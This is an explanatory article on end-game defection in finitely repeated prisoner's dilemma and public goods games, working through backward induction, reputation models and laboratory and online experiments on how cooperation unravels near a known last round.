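# End-game defection and shortened time horizons in human cooperation

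## What is a last round, and why should it change behaviour?

End-game defection is the breakdown of cooperation that can occur when people know their dealings with each other are about to end. Much everyday cooperation depends on people expecting to meet again. A supplier delivers good parts this month partly because the buyer could go elsewhere next month. If both know this month's order is the last, that reason disappears, though others may remain. Economists and political scientists have looked for the effect in laboratory games, among chief executives close to retirement and among politicians who cannot stand for re-election. Researchers now also look for it in large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

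The reasoning starts with a small game from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose.

### The game played once

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting benefits a player at the partner's expense, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each freedom for testifying against the other. Prison sentences are awkward to add up, so most authors use points or money. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) uses the dollar payoffs below. Each cell gives your payoff first and your partner's second.

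| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If your partner cooperates, you get 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If your partner defects, you get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting earns you more in both cases, so you should defect whatever you expect your partner to do. Your partner faces the same payoffs, so two players who reason correctly get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

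In this one-shot game, the players meet only once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument for defecting requires only that each player know his or her own payoffs. Players don't need to judge each other's character or intelligence.

### Playing again, with no fixed end

Repetition changes the problem because a player can respond to what the partner did earlier. In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, had a pair of players play a lopsided version of the game one hundred times. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reprints the objection that the mathematician John Nash sent them. Nash wrote that the hundred rounds were one large game rather than a hundred separate tests, and that a strategy in it is a complete plan that includes reactions to the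 other player's moves.

Nash also described a plan in which a player cooperates until the partner defects, then defects ever after. Game theorists now call it the grim trigger. If the game has no fixed end, two players who both follow this plan are in equilibrium when they are likely enough to meet again. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing plan alone.

Let δ (the Greek letter delta) be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. The first round is certain, the second takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. Two players who cooperate throughout can each expect

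3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects in the first round gets 5 at once. From then on the partner defects, the best reply is to defect as well, and every later round is worth 1. The expected total is

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation pays at least as well as defection when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. *Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Georgia, gives the same threshold for these payoffs. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not change the threshold, because the chance of continuing is the same in every round, so the player always faces the same comparison.

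Defecting gains two points now (5 instead of 3) and loses two points in every later round (1 instead of 3), so the players can sustain cooperation if they expect, on average, at least one more round after this one. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which reaches one at the threshold of δ = 1/2. At δ = 0.9, cooperating earns an expected 30 points and defecting earns 14. At δ = 0.2, cooperating earns 3.75 and defecting earns 5.25.

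A milder punishment deters defection only if the game is expected to last longer. Under tit for tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains two points in the first round but loses three in the next, when the tit-for-tat player retaliates. The loss deters defection only if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. If a player cooperates unconditionally, the partner can defect and earn 5 in every round instead of 3, so there is no deterrence however long the game lasts.

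The "shadow of the future" is Axelrod's term for the influence that expected later rounds have on what a player does now. People have used the idea to explain why customers tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones. A large enough shadow makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who both always defect are also in equilibrium, at any value of δ, since neither can gain by being the only one to cooperate.

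Some authors treat δ as patience, the weight a player puts on future points compared with present ones, and the algebra is the same. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs above but works with the probability that the game *stops* after each round, which is 1 − δ.

### Fixing the end at round ten

Now suppose the game is the same, except that both players know it will last exactly ten rounds. In round ten, the final round, the players have a history but no later round in which to reward or punish each other.

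We can analyse such a game by backward induction, solving it from the last round to the first and assuming best play at each step. The philosopher David Hume gave a two-step version long before anyone formulated the prisoner's dilemma. Your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow. If I help you today, you will have no reason to help me tomorrow, because your harvest will already be in. I foresee this, so I leave you to work alone and you do the same to me. Because neither of us can trust the other, both crops are lost.

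In the last round of a ten-round game, nothing can change the points from rounds one to nine, so only the payoffs in the table matter. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, so the players should both defect and get 1 each, regardless of how they played earlier.

In round nine, both players can work out that round ten will bring each of them 1 point whatever they do now. Adding that point to every cell still leaves defecting ahead, by 6 points to 4 if the partner cooperates and by 2 to 1 if the partner defects, so both defect. In round eight, each player can expect 2 points from the last two rounds, again regardless of the present choice, so both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

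| Round | Points to come afterwards | If partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | If partner defects: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 / 6 | 1 / 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 / 7 | 2 / 3 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 1 | 9 | 12 / 14 | 9 / 10 |

Each player finishes with 10 points instead of the 30 that ten rounds of cooperation would have brought. Game theorists use the term "unravelling" for the spread of defection from the last round back through earlier rounds.

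The grim trigger does not prevent defection here. In round nine, the threat "If you defect now, I will defect in round ten" has no force, because the player making it will defect in round ten anyway. Both players will therefore defect in round nine too, so the same threat fails in round eight.

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) states the formal result that always defecting is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. A pair of plans is subgame-perfect if each is a best reply to the other from every point the game could reach, including points the plans would never lead to. This requirement rules out empty threats. The result is the same whether the game lasts ten rounds or a thousand.

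### What the argument assumes

Real players often depart from this prediction, and some may have good reason to, so the argument's exact assumptions matter.

The backward induction argument assumes that the last round is common knowledge: both players know which round it is, each knows that the other knows, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible in equilibrium.

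A shared upper limit on the number of rounds is enough to start the induction, even if the players don't know which round will be last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper who cannot make more than one sale a second and will not live a thousand years. The shopkeeper and a customer can therefore be sure that they will do business fewer than a trillion times. They would defect if they ever reached that limit, so the induction could start there. Taken at face value, this argument implies that cooperation would unravel in every human relationship. The reply is that the standard model assumes the players know from the start the chance of continuing after each round. If that chance ever fell to zero, the shopkeeper and the customer would already know today which sale would be their last, and hardly anyone knows that.

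The argument also assumes that players care only about their own payoffs in the table. In principle, game theorists can let those numbers stand for anything a person values, but an experimenter controls only the money. Suppose that betraying a cooperative partner feels as bad to you as losing three points. Defecting on a cooperator is then worth 2 to you and cooperating is worth 3, so you cooperate, even in round ten. If your partner defects, you still prefer 1 to 0, so you defect too. This makes you a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates as long as the partner does, even when defecting would earn more. In the last round, a conditional cooperator no longer has to fear punishment but still dislikes betraying a cooperative partner.

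Defecting before the last round also depends on what each player believes about the other. Pal and colleagues point out that defection is optimal in a known last round regardless of what one believes about one's opponent. But to defect in round nine for the reason given above, you must be confident that your partner will defect in round ten whatever you do. For round eight, you must also be confident that your partner has the same confidence in you. Each earlier round adds another layer of belief, so round one requires nine. Aumann (1994), in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality*, proves that if rationality is common knowledge, players do reach the outcome that backward induction predicts. The proof covers games in which players move in turn and see every earlier move, as in a long series of Hume's harvests. It does not strictly cover the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma,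 where players choose simultaneously, although the induction runs in much the same way. Both cases rely on the demanding assumption that a player will keep expecting defection from a partner who has so far only cooperated.

Finally, what happens in the game must have no consequences outside it. If a future employer is watching round ten, or a court can punish a cheat afterwards, the choice in the last round with this partner still has later consequences, and the payoffs in the table are wrong because they leave those out.

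### One-shot games, final rounds and short horizons

With no rounds to follow, a one-shot game and a final round call for the same choice on the assumptions above, because the past cannot affect the payoffs still to come. But players in a final round know something about each other. They may feel gratitude or bear a grudge, and they may have fallen into a habit. A stranger who cooperates in a one-shot game may therefore have quite different reasons from a partner who cooperates in round ten after nine good rounds.

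A last-period effect is a change in behaviour that occurs because no later round, term or year remains. To find one, an observer has to compare the last round with what the same player did, or would have done, with more rounds to come. A one-shot game has no earlier rounds to compare. If a player defects in it, the observer learns that the player defects when there is no future, but not whether the player would have cooperated if more rounds had followed.

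A horizon is how much future a person or system still expects to have in a relationship, job or task, and it can be short without anyone knowing where it ends. With δ = 0.6, the players can expect only two and a half rounds in total, yet cooperation is worth 7.5 points and defection 6.5, so cooperation can hold. In a game of exactly one thousand rounds, by contrast, the theory predicts defection from the start because the players know which round is the last.

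Cooperation is at risk when players can foresee their horizon shrinking. If both can tell in advance that from some round onwards the chance of continuing will be too low to deter defection, they will expect defection from that round, and cooperation can unravel backwards from there even though the game has no certain last round. An ageing business partner with uncertain health might be in this position, though hardly anyone could predict the date of the last deal.

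### An employee's last month

Outside the laboratory, a further difficulty is that the people about to leave are not a random sample. In an invented example, call centre staff are supposed to write up notes after each call. The notes take a few minutes to write and help whichever colleague takes that customer's next call. Managers check them when they set the annual bonus. Staff who are staying write up 90% of their calls, while those in their last month write up 60%.

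The manager wants to know how much of the 30-percentage-point gap in note-writing comes from the approaching exit, which removes any hope of a bonus. Suppose she looks up what the same leavers were doing a year earlier, before any of them had thought of going, and finds that they wrote up 70%. Then twenty of the thirty points were already there. Those twenty are a selection effect, the part of a difference that arises because those who reach the end are a different kind of person. Perhaps people who dislike the job both skip the notes and quit. The other ten points are the incentive effect, the part of the change that comes from losing future rewards and punishments, provided that nothing else about the job changed in the meantime. If leavers spend their last weeks training a replacement, for example, they may skip notes for lack of time.

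A cleaner test would let chance decide who faces an ending. Suppose the company has to shut one of its branches, picks it by lot and gives everyone there a month's notice. Keen and careless employees there now face the same ending, so if note-writing falls relative to the branches that stay open, the cause can't be who chose to leave, though it could still be anger at the closure.

The leavers still write up 60% of their calls, even with no bonus to earn. Some may like their colleagues or take pride in the work, and others may want a good reference. Only the last motive depends on a future reward, and the figure alone doesn't show which of these motives the leavers have.

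Selection can also hide an incentive effect. Suppose the call centre dismisses careless staff early, so that only careful ones reach retirement. They write up 97% of their calls for years, then 90% in their final month. Everyone else also writes up 90%, so the retirees' final month looks ordinary by comparison.

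## How do people play when they know which round is the last?

When two players in a laboratory know the number of rounds and have had some practice, they usually cooperate for part of the game and stop shortly before the end. Backward induction predicts that they will defect from the start, which most laboratory players don't do.

The economists Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker described this pattern in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986). Participants played 25 ten-round games in a row, changing partners after each game. Embrey and colleagues, who review the experiment, report that players took some time to settle into the pattern. The share of pairs in which both players cooperated for a while, one defected, and both then defected for the rest of the game rose from 17.8% in the first five games to 95.6% in the last five.

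Selten and Stoecker also tried to determine when each player had intended to defect. If a player's partner defected first, the player's own moves didn't reveal the plan, so Selten and Stoecker inferred it from written comments and stated expectations. The average intended round fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth, or by about one round every seven games. Backward induction predicts a shift in this direction, though the average was still far from round one. Because Selten and Stoecker could infer intentions only for some players, and for different ones in each game, some of the shift may reflect a change in who was included in the average.

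### Why early experiments seemed to disagree

In Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), experience seemed to make players more cooperative. Fourteen people played 20 games of ten rounds each. On average, they first defected in round 1.5 of the first game and in round 5.5 of the last.

To find out why the results differed, Embrey and colleagues obtained the raw data from five earlier experiments, including this one, with 340 players in total. In games of eight or ten rounds, cooperation rose with practice in the first round and mostly fell in the last. Depending on the experiment, 36–61% of players cooperated in the first round of their first game, and 63–93% did so in the first round of their last game. Final-round cooperation went from 14–37% in the first game to 0–27% in the last. In two-round games, by contrast, first-round cooperation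 fell from 18–32% in the first game to about 14% in the last.

Embrey and colleagues attribute the conflict to the way people learn to use threshold strategies. A player with a threshold strategy picks a round k, cooperates before it, and defects from then on. If either player defects before round k, the player following the strategy defects in every later round. Always defecting is a threshold strategy with k = 1, and the grim trigger is one with k set beyond the last round.

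Beginners tend to play less consistently than experienced players. They may defect in round two, go back to cooperating in round four and defect again in round five. In the first game of the earlier experiments with eight or more rounds, less than half of play fitted any threshold strategy. By the last game, more than three-quarters did in all but one case.

Suppose a player plans to cooperate for four rounds and defect from the fifth. In her early games she follows this plan only 60% of the time and otherwise defects too soon. In later games she always follows it, so her first defection comes later on average, even though her plan has not changed. Her last cooperation tends to come earlier, because she no longer returns to cooperating after defecting. An experimenter will conclude that she has become more cooperative if they look only at first defections, but less cooperative if they look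 only at last cooperation.

The Andreoni and Miller data fit this account. The share of play consistent with a threshold strategy rose from 29% to 79% over the 20 games. Cooperation in the last round declined quickly. In earlier rounds it rose at first, then began to fall once cooperation in the next round had become rare enough.

### Varying the length and the payoffs

Most earlier experimenters had used a single game length and a single set of payoffs, so Embrey and colleagues ran a new experiment that varied both. They recruited 212 students at New York University to play 20 or 30 games each. Some played only four-round games and others only eight-round games. In each round, two cooperators earned 51 units each and two defectors earned 39 each. In the "easy" version, a player who defected on a cooperator earned 63 and left the cooperator with 22. In the "difficult" version those payoffs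 were 87 and 5, which increased both the temptation to defect and the risk of cooperating.

To compare the versions, they asked how confident you must be in your partner before it pays to start by cooperating. The calculation allows only two plans, the grim trigger and always defecting. Take the ten-round game from the previous section, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let p be the chance that your partner follows the grim trigger. If you follow it too, you earn 30 points against such a partner and 9 against one who always defects. If you always defect, you earn 14 and 10. The two plans are equally good when

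30p + 9(1 − p) = 14p + 10(1 − p),

which gives p = 1/17, or about 6%. In a four-round game with the same payoffs, the answer is 20%, and in a two-round game you would have to be certain. Extra rounds add to what two cooperators can gain, while a player who cooperates with a defector still loses out in only one round. The calculation ignores the more profitable plan of cooperating until the last round and then defecting, so it is a rough gauge of how attractive cooperation looks at the start, and not a solution to the game.

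The table gives the same measure for the new experiment's payoffs, along with the cooperation rates Embrey and colleagues observed in games 1–15 and 16–30.

| Version | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, earlier → later games | Last-round cooperation, earlier → later games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% |
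| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% |

By the later games, hardly anyone cooperated in the last round of any of the four versions. First-round cooperation ranged from 20% to 88% across the versions, although backward induction predicts none in any of them.

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the two middle versions, the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round one, would require the same confidence. This let them test a common belief among researchers that people cooperate in long games because they cannot reason back through so many rounds. If that were the main reason, players should cooperate more in the difficult eight-round game. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two, though the gap reached 12 percentage points in the later games, and with three sessions per version the experiment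 could have missed a modest difference. When the payoffs stayed the same, going from four rounds to eight raised first-round cooperation in the later games by 38 percentage points in the difficult version and 43 in the easy one. Embrey and colleagues conclude that extra rounds encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable, not by making the end harder to reason back from.

### How the threshold moves

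The shift towards earlier defection is clearest in the easy eight-round game, where players cooperated most. Cooperation declined first in round eight. In round seven it rose briefly and then fell steadily, and in round six it rose for longer and then fell slowly. Among pairs who got past the first round without defecting, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier for every ten games played. After 30 games, cooperation in round one was still close to 90%.

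Players have a reason to start defecting one round before they expect their partner to. Suppose, in the ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that you expect your partner to defect from round eight. If you do the same, you earn 7 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 24 points. If you defect from round seven, you earn 18 for the first six rounds, 5 for the seventh and 3 for the rest, making 26. Defecting from round six earns only 24, because your partner retaliates in round seven. The best reply to a partner who plans to defect from round k is therefore to defect from round k − 1. If your partner makes the same calculation, defection will start earlier over successive games, moving towards round one.

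But you don't know your partner's threshold, and partners differ. If your partner would never defect first, you earn 26 points by defecting from round seven and 32 by waiting until round ten. A player who keeps meeting such partners has reason to defect later. Embrey and colleagues see this variation among partners as one of the things that can counteract unravelling.

Cooperation also depends on how fast the partner can react. A player who defects first gains only until the partner responds, which in these games takes a full round. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, compared eight-round games with a version in which players could change their choice at any moment. Cooperation was far higher in the continuous version, even though players also knew when it would end.

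### Testing the effect of a known end

Cooperation might fall during a game for reasons unrelated to the end, such as boredom or a grudge. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, addressed this by comparing games of a fixed length with games that ended at random but had the same expected length. Players were much more likely to cooperate in the first round when the end was random, which suggests that knowing when the game would end made them less cooperative.

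In both kinds of game, the experimenter set the length. Outside the laboratory, people often choose how long to commit, and Schneider and Weber (2013) let their players do the same. Conditional cooperators were more likely than others to choose long relationships. Longer games produced more cooperation even when the experimenters set the length, and still more when the players chose it. As with the call centre's leavers, a simple comparison of people in long and short relationships would therefore mix the effect of length on people's incentives with differences in who chooses each length.

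### What teams say to each other

Players' moves alone reveal little about how they think about the end of the game. Kagel and McGee (2016), in *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, therefore had teams of two play against other teams. Teammates discussed the game freely before choosing each move together, and the experimenters recorded what they said.

According to Embrey and colleagues, teams defected earlier than individuals and their cooperation unravelled faster, though some cooperation survived throughout. In their discussions, team members tried to guess when their opponents would defect so they could defect one round earlier. They did not account for the other team planning the same thing. They also tended to stick with the same round for defecting from one game to the next.

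These players were therefore using one step of backward induction without carrying the argument back to round one. When they moved their threshold, they were responding to what earlier opponents had done. Kagel and McGee interpret this as a failure of common knowledge of rationality, which Aumann's proof assumes.

The discussions may not accurately reflect how individuals think, since talking can itself change how people play. Cooper and Kagel (2022) examined this in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in IRPD Games*, which studied games without a fixed end. In one condition, each player had a silent partner who belonged to the team but had no say in its choices. These players behaved much like individuals, so the effect of teams came largely from talking and deciding together rather than from merely having a teammate. If the same holds when the end is known, people who discuss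 the last round with a colleague will probably defect sooner than those who think about it alone.

### Giving to a common pool

Experimenters have also studied endings in public goods games, where several people decide how much to pay into a pool that benefits the whole group. In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) put players into groups of five and gave each of them 50 tokens per round for ten rounds. A kept token was worth one cent to its owner, while a token in the pool earned half a cent for each of the five members, or two and a half cents in total. Each player would earn $1.25 per round if everyone contributed all their tokens, and 50 cents if nobody contributed. But whatever the others did, a player gained half a cent by keeping a token instead of contributing it. The game is a five-person prisoner's dilemma in which players can cooperate to varying degrees, and backward induction predicts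 that nobody will contribute in any round.

Andreoni ran two versions of the experiment. "Partners" played all ten rounds with the same four people. A computer reshuffled the groups of "Strangers" after every round, so each round was close to a one-shot game.

| Average tokens given | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 24.1 | 18.4 | 13.7 | 5.8 |
| Strangers | 25.4 | 23.1 | 14.0 | 12.2 |

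Giving declined over the ten rounds, whereas experienced players in the long prisoner's dilemma games tend to keep cooperating and then stop. A known end cannot be the only cause of the decline, because earlier researchers saw a similar one when players did not know the number of rounds. Strangers also gave less as time went on, although they were never in a lasting group.

The last round did seem to have its own effect. The share of Partners who gave nothing stayed at 40% from round seven to round nine, then jumped to 70% in round ten. Among Strangers, it rose from 30% in round nine to 42.5% in round ten. These increases amount to nine of the 30 Partners and five of the 40 Strangers, so the comparison suggests a last-round effect among Partners but doesn't measure it precisely.

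### The restart effect

One explanation for the gradual decline is that people need time to understand the game. At first they may not see that keeping a token always pays them more than giving it, and giving falls as more of them notice. Andreoni tested this by unexpectedly telling one set of players, after the tenth round, that they would play another ten. The budget allowed for only three of these, but that was enough to observe the reaction.

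The 15 Partners in this run went back to giving nearly what they had given in round one, on average 0.2 tokens less, and six of them gave exactly the same amount. Their giving over the next two rounds also stayed close to what it had been in rounds two and three. The 20 Strangers reacted too, but briefly. Their average rose from 9.9 tokens in round ten to 14.5 in round eleven, then fell to 5.3 by round thirteen.

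The restart effect rules out learning the payoffs as the whole cause of the decline. If players had given less only because they had worked out that giving cost them money, they would still have known this in round eleven, and the announcement should not have changed how much they gave.

Players could still be learning about each other. By round ten, they have found out how little the others are willing to give, and a new series lets them hope that everyone will start afresh. It also gives Partners nine more rounds together after round eleven, so they can again expect later rewards for giving. Andreoni's restart doesn't separate these possibilities, though the weaker response among Strangers suggests that staying with the same people matters.

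The comparison in the first ten rounds is harder to interpret. If people gave in order to encourage others to give later, Partners should have given more than Strangers. In Andreoni's experiment they gave less in every round. *Partners and strangers revisited* (Croson, 1996) repeated the experiment with groups of four and found that Partners gave more. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) collected 13 such comparisons. Partners gave more in five, Strangers gave more in four, and there was no difference in the other four. But both restart experiments found a much stronger rebound among Partners.

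Misunderstanding explains part of the giving. Andreoni and Croson describe a 1995 experiment in which some players were paid according to their rank within the group. Giving could only hurt these players' rank, so those who still gave had presumably misunderstood. Andreoni estimated that at least a third of cooperation in the ordinary game came from confusion and at least 43% from a taste for cooperation. Giving should fall as confused players catch on, but the restart shows that many players who stop giving are ready to begin again.

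### Four weeks of ten-round games

Laboratory sessions usually last an hour or two, too short to show how people would play after hundreds of games. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) recruited 113 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The players logged in at a fixed time on 20 consecutive weekdays and played 20 ten-round games a day, each with a randomly chosen anonymous partner. In each round, both players earned 5 points if they both cooperated and 3 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 1. Ninety-four people met the requirement to attend at least 18 days, and they played an average of 375 games each.

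During the first week, play developed much as in the shorter experiments. Cooperation in rounds nine and ten fell from day to day, and first defections came earlier. Mao and colleagues compared the pattern of first defections on successive days and found significant changes up to day seven but none afterwards. The test could have missed a very slow decline, though two other measures levelled off at about the same time.

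Throughout the four weeks, between 15% and 20% of games contained no defection. Both players in such a game must be unwilling to defect first. If 40% of players are unwilling and partners are matched at random, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of games should pair two of them, which falls within the observed range.

From day seven onwards, 36 of the 94 players followed the grim trigger in at least 80% of their games, cooperating to the end unless their partner defected. Mao and colleagues call them resilient cooperators. On every day after the first, they earned less on average than the other players. In a survey at the end, 38 people said they had deliberately kept cooperating in this way despite seeing others behave selfishly, and 33 of them were among the 36 resilient cooperators.

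Most of the others had also begun by cooperating to the end. One wrote that after being cheated repeatedly in the final rounds, he or she "inevitably began defecting first on the last round, then in the 9th". This person would have looked like a resilient cooperator in a one-day experiment.

In the survey, some players said they kept cooperating out of concern for their partner's welfare or a sense of fairness, while others thought cooperation served their own interests over so many games. Chakraborty (2023), in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, has since designed an experiment to tell several such motives apart.

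### Do the resilient players hold cooperation up?

Mao and colleagues suspected that the resilient 40% had stopped the unravelling among everyone else. To test this, they simulated a population of 100 players and varied the share of resilient cooperators. The other players could change their threshold after every game. For each of them, the program counted the strategies that past opponents had used, calculated the expected score of each possible threshold against that mix, and made higher-scoring thresholds more likely in the next game.

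In simulations without resilient cooperators, the round from which players planned to defect moved from round ten to round one over 400 games. When 40% of players were resilient cooperators, the others most commonly planned to defect from round nine, and many chose round eight or ten. This pattern closely resembled what the human players did, and it remained stable over 4,000 simulated games. With fewer than about 10% resilient cooperators, cooperation unravelled all the way to the first round.

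The experiment's payoffs show why the slide stops. Suppose 40% of players are resilient cooperators, who never defect first, and the other 60% all defect from round seven. Defecting one round earlier, in round six, earns you 5 × 5 + 7 + 4 × 3 = 44 points against either type. Waiting until round ten earns you 9 × 5 + 7 = 52 against a resilient cooperator and 6 × 5 + 1 + 3 × 3 = 40 against one of the others. The average is 0.4 × 52 + 0.6 × 40 = 44.8, so waiting is slightly better. Without resilient cooperators, waiting would earn only 40, and defecting in round six would be better.

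The simulation shows that a large enough minority of cooperators could stop the unravelling if they never give in and the other players learn roughly as the model assumes. Mao and colleagues did not test whether cooperation would collapse among real people if the cooperators were removed. Their model also failed to reproduce the rise in cooperation from one day to the next. In the first game of a new day, cooperation was about 17 percentage points higher in round nine and 14 points higher in round ten than in the last game of the previous day. Partners changed at random throughout, so a night's break was apparently enough to produce a small restart effect.

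### Does cooperation disappear in the long run?

Researchers agree that cooperation among experienced players drops sharply as a known end approaches, but not on whether the drop would spread back to the first round if people played enough games.

Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and then simulated up to 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80% after far more games than any student had played, but slowly falling. In the other three versions, cooperation soon dropped below 10%. When they gave the simulated players from the easy eight-round game the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% within 50 games, even though the players' initial beliefs and ways of learning were unchanged. When they removed the most cooperative players, cooperation unravelled faster, but the effect seemed limited.

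That last result fits poorly with the findings of Mao and colleagues, who give the most cooperative players the central role. Payoffs may partly explain the difference. By the measure in the table above, a player in the four-week experiment needed only 11% confidence in the partner to start by cooperating, less than in any of the four versions the students played. Players may be much more willing to keep cooperating when a betrayal loses them two points than when it loses them most of a round's earnings.

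The online players also had more of a shared future than it might seem. Each belonged to a group of about 50, so over 400 games they would have met every other member around eight times. They could not recognise one another, but they could have worked out that they were playing the same people again and that defecting might make the whole group less cooperative. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation might not last without that expectation. Embrey and colleagues accept that cooperation could settle above zero where the payoffs favour it. Deciding between the two accounts would require an equally long experiment with harsher payoffs and a much larger pool of partners.

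## Why do people cooperate until close to the end?

Backward induction predicts defection in every round, which is nearly right for the last round but badly wrong for the first. In the easy eight-round game of Embrey and colleagues, 88% of experienced players cooperated in round one and only 3% in round eight. The puzzle is why people who are going to defect in the last round cooperate in earlier ones.

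Each of the main explanations drops one of the assumptions behind backward induction. Players may doubt that their partner is selfish, care about more than their own points, ignore small gains, or be unsure when the game will end.

### Pretending to be a conditional cooperator

If your partner might be a conditional cooperator, you can gain by acting like one too, even if you are entirely selfish. This keeps your partner cooperating for most of the game, and you defect near the end. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues formally modelled this behaviour in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), and economists now call it reputation building.

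A simplified case shows why a small doubt about your partner's strategy is enough to sustain cooperation. You play N rounds with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the first section. Your partner either plays tit for tat throughout, with probability p, or always defects. You can either defect in every round or cooperate until the last round and then defect. Under the second plan, if your partner defects earlier, you defect from then on.

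| Your plan | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Pretend | 3(N − 1) + 5 = 3N + 2 | 0 + (N − 1) = N − 1 |
| Always defect | 5 + (N − 1) = N + 4 | N |

Against a tit-for-tat partner, pretending earns 2N − 2 points more. Against a constant defector it costs one point, the one you lose by cooperating in round one. Pretending is therefore better when

p(2N − 2) > 1 − p,

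which simplifies to p > 1/(2N − 1).

For cooperation to be worthwhile, the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player must be above one third in a two-round game, 14% in a four-round game, and about 5% in a ten-round game. With ten rounds, you risk one point to gain eighteen. The previous section's calculation for the same game gave 6% because the grim-trigger player there passed up the extra two points in the last round.

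This works even if the partner isn't kind. Kreps and colleagues allow for doubt about the other player's options, motivation or behaviour, so it is enough that the partner might copy your moves out of habit.

### When the partner may be pretending too

The example is easy because you can identify a constant defector after one round. The full model replaces the constant defector with a rational partner, who can also pretend to be cooperative. You then learn much less from a cooperative first round, and you have to worry that your partner will defect just before you do.

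Suppose you are in round nine of ten, and your partner plays tit for tat with probability q and is otherwise selfish. Assume a selfish partner will defect this round. If you cooperate now and defect in round ten, you earn 8 points against a tit-for-tat player and 1 against a selfish one. If you defect in both rounds, you earn 6 and 2. Cooperating is better only if q is above one third. The threshold is higher if a selfish partner might cooperate in round nine, because you could exploit that by defecting. A player who started with a 5% belief that their partner plays tit for tat, and has learned nothing since, should therefore have stopped cooperating by round nine.

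Earlier in the game, the comparison favours cooperation. Suppose n rounds remain, including the present one, and that once either player defects, both defect for the rest of the game. Compared with defecting now, cooperating until the last round gains you 2n − 2 points if your partner is a genuine conditional cooperator. If your partner is selfish, the worst that can happen is that he or she cooperates now and betrays you in the next round, which leaves you 3 points worse off than if you had struck first. Cooperating is therefore better, however badly timed the betrayal, when

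p(2n − 2) > 3(1 − p).

If p is 5%, this holds whenever 30 or more rounds remain. If p is 40%, close to the share of resilient cooperators in Mao and colleagues' four-week experiment, four rounds are enough, so selfish players in a ten-round game should cooperate at least until round seven.

Neither figure depends on how long the game lasts. With a 5% doubt, a selfish pair would cooperate for at least the first 971 rounds of a thousand-round game, where backward induction predicts no cooperation. Kreps and colleagues similarly prove that, in the full model, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game.

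Andreoni and Miller tested the model by telling some players that they had a certain chance of facing a computer programmed to play tit for tat. The higher the chance, the more people cooperated, and Andreoni and Miller concluded that the results strongly supported the model. The experiment shows that people respond when an experimenter leads them to believe they may face such an opponent, but not how much of ordinary cooperation comes from selfish players pretending to be cooperative.

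### Separating strategy from goodwill

People's moves alone are not enough to determine why they cooperate until close to the end. Someone who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth may be a selfish player who has been pretending to be cooperative, or may equally be a conditional cooperator who expects the partner to defect in round ten and doesn't want to be the only one cooperating.

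Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, found a way to tell strategic cooperators from non-strategic ones. The players moved one after the other, so the second mover knew what the first had done. Each player also made one choice in case the round was the last and another in case more rounds followed.

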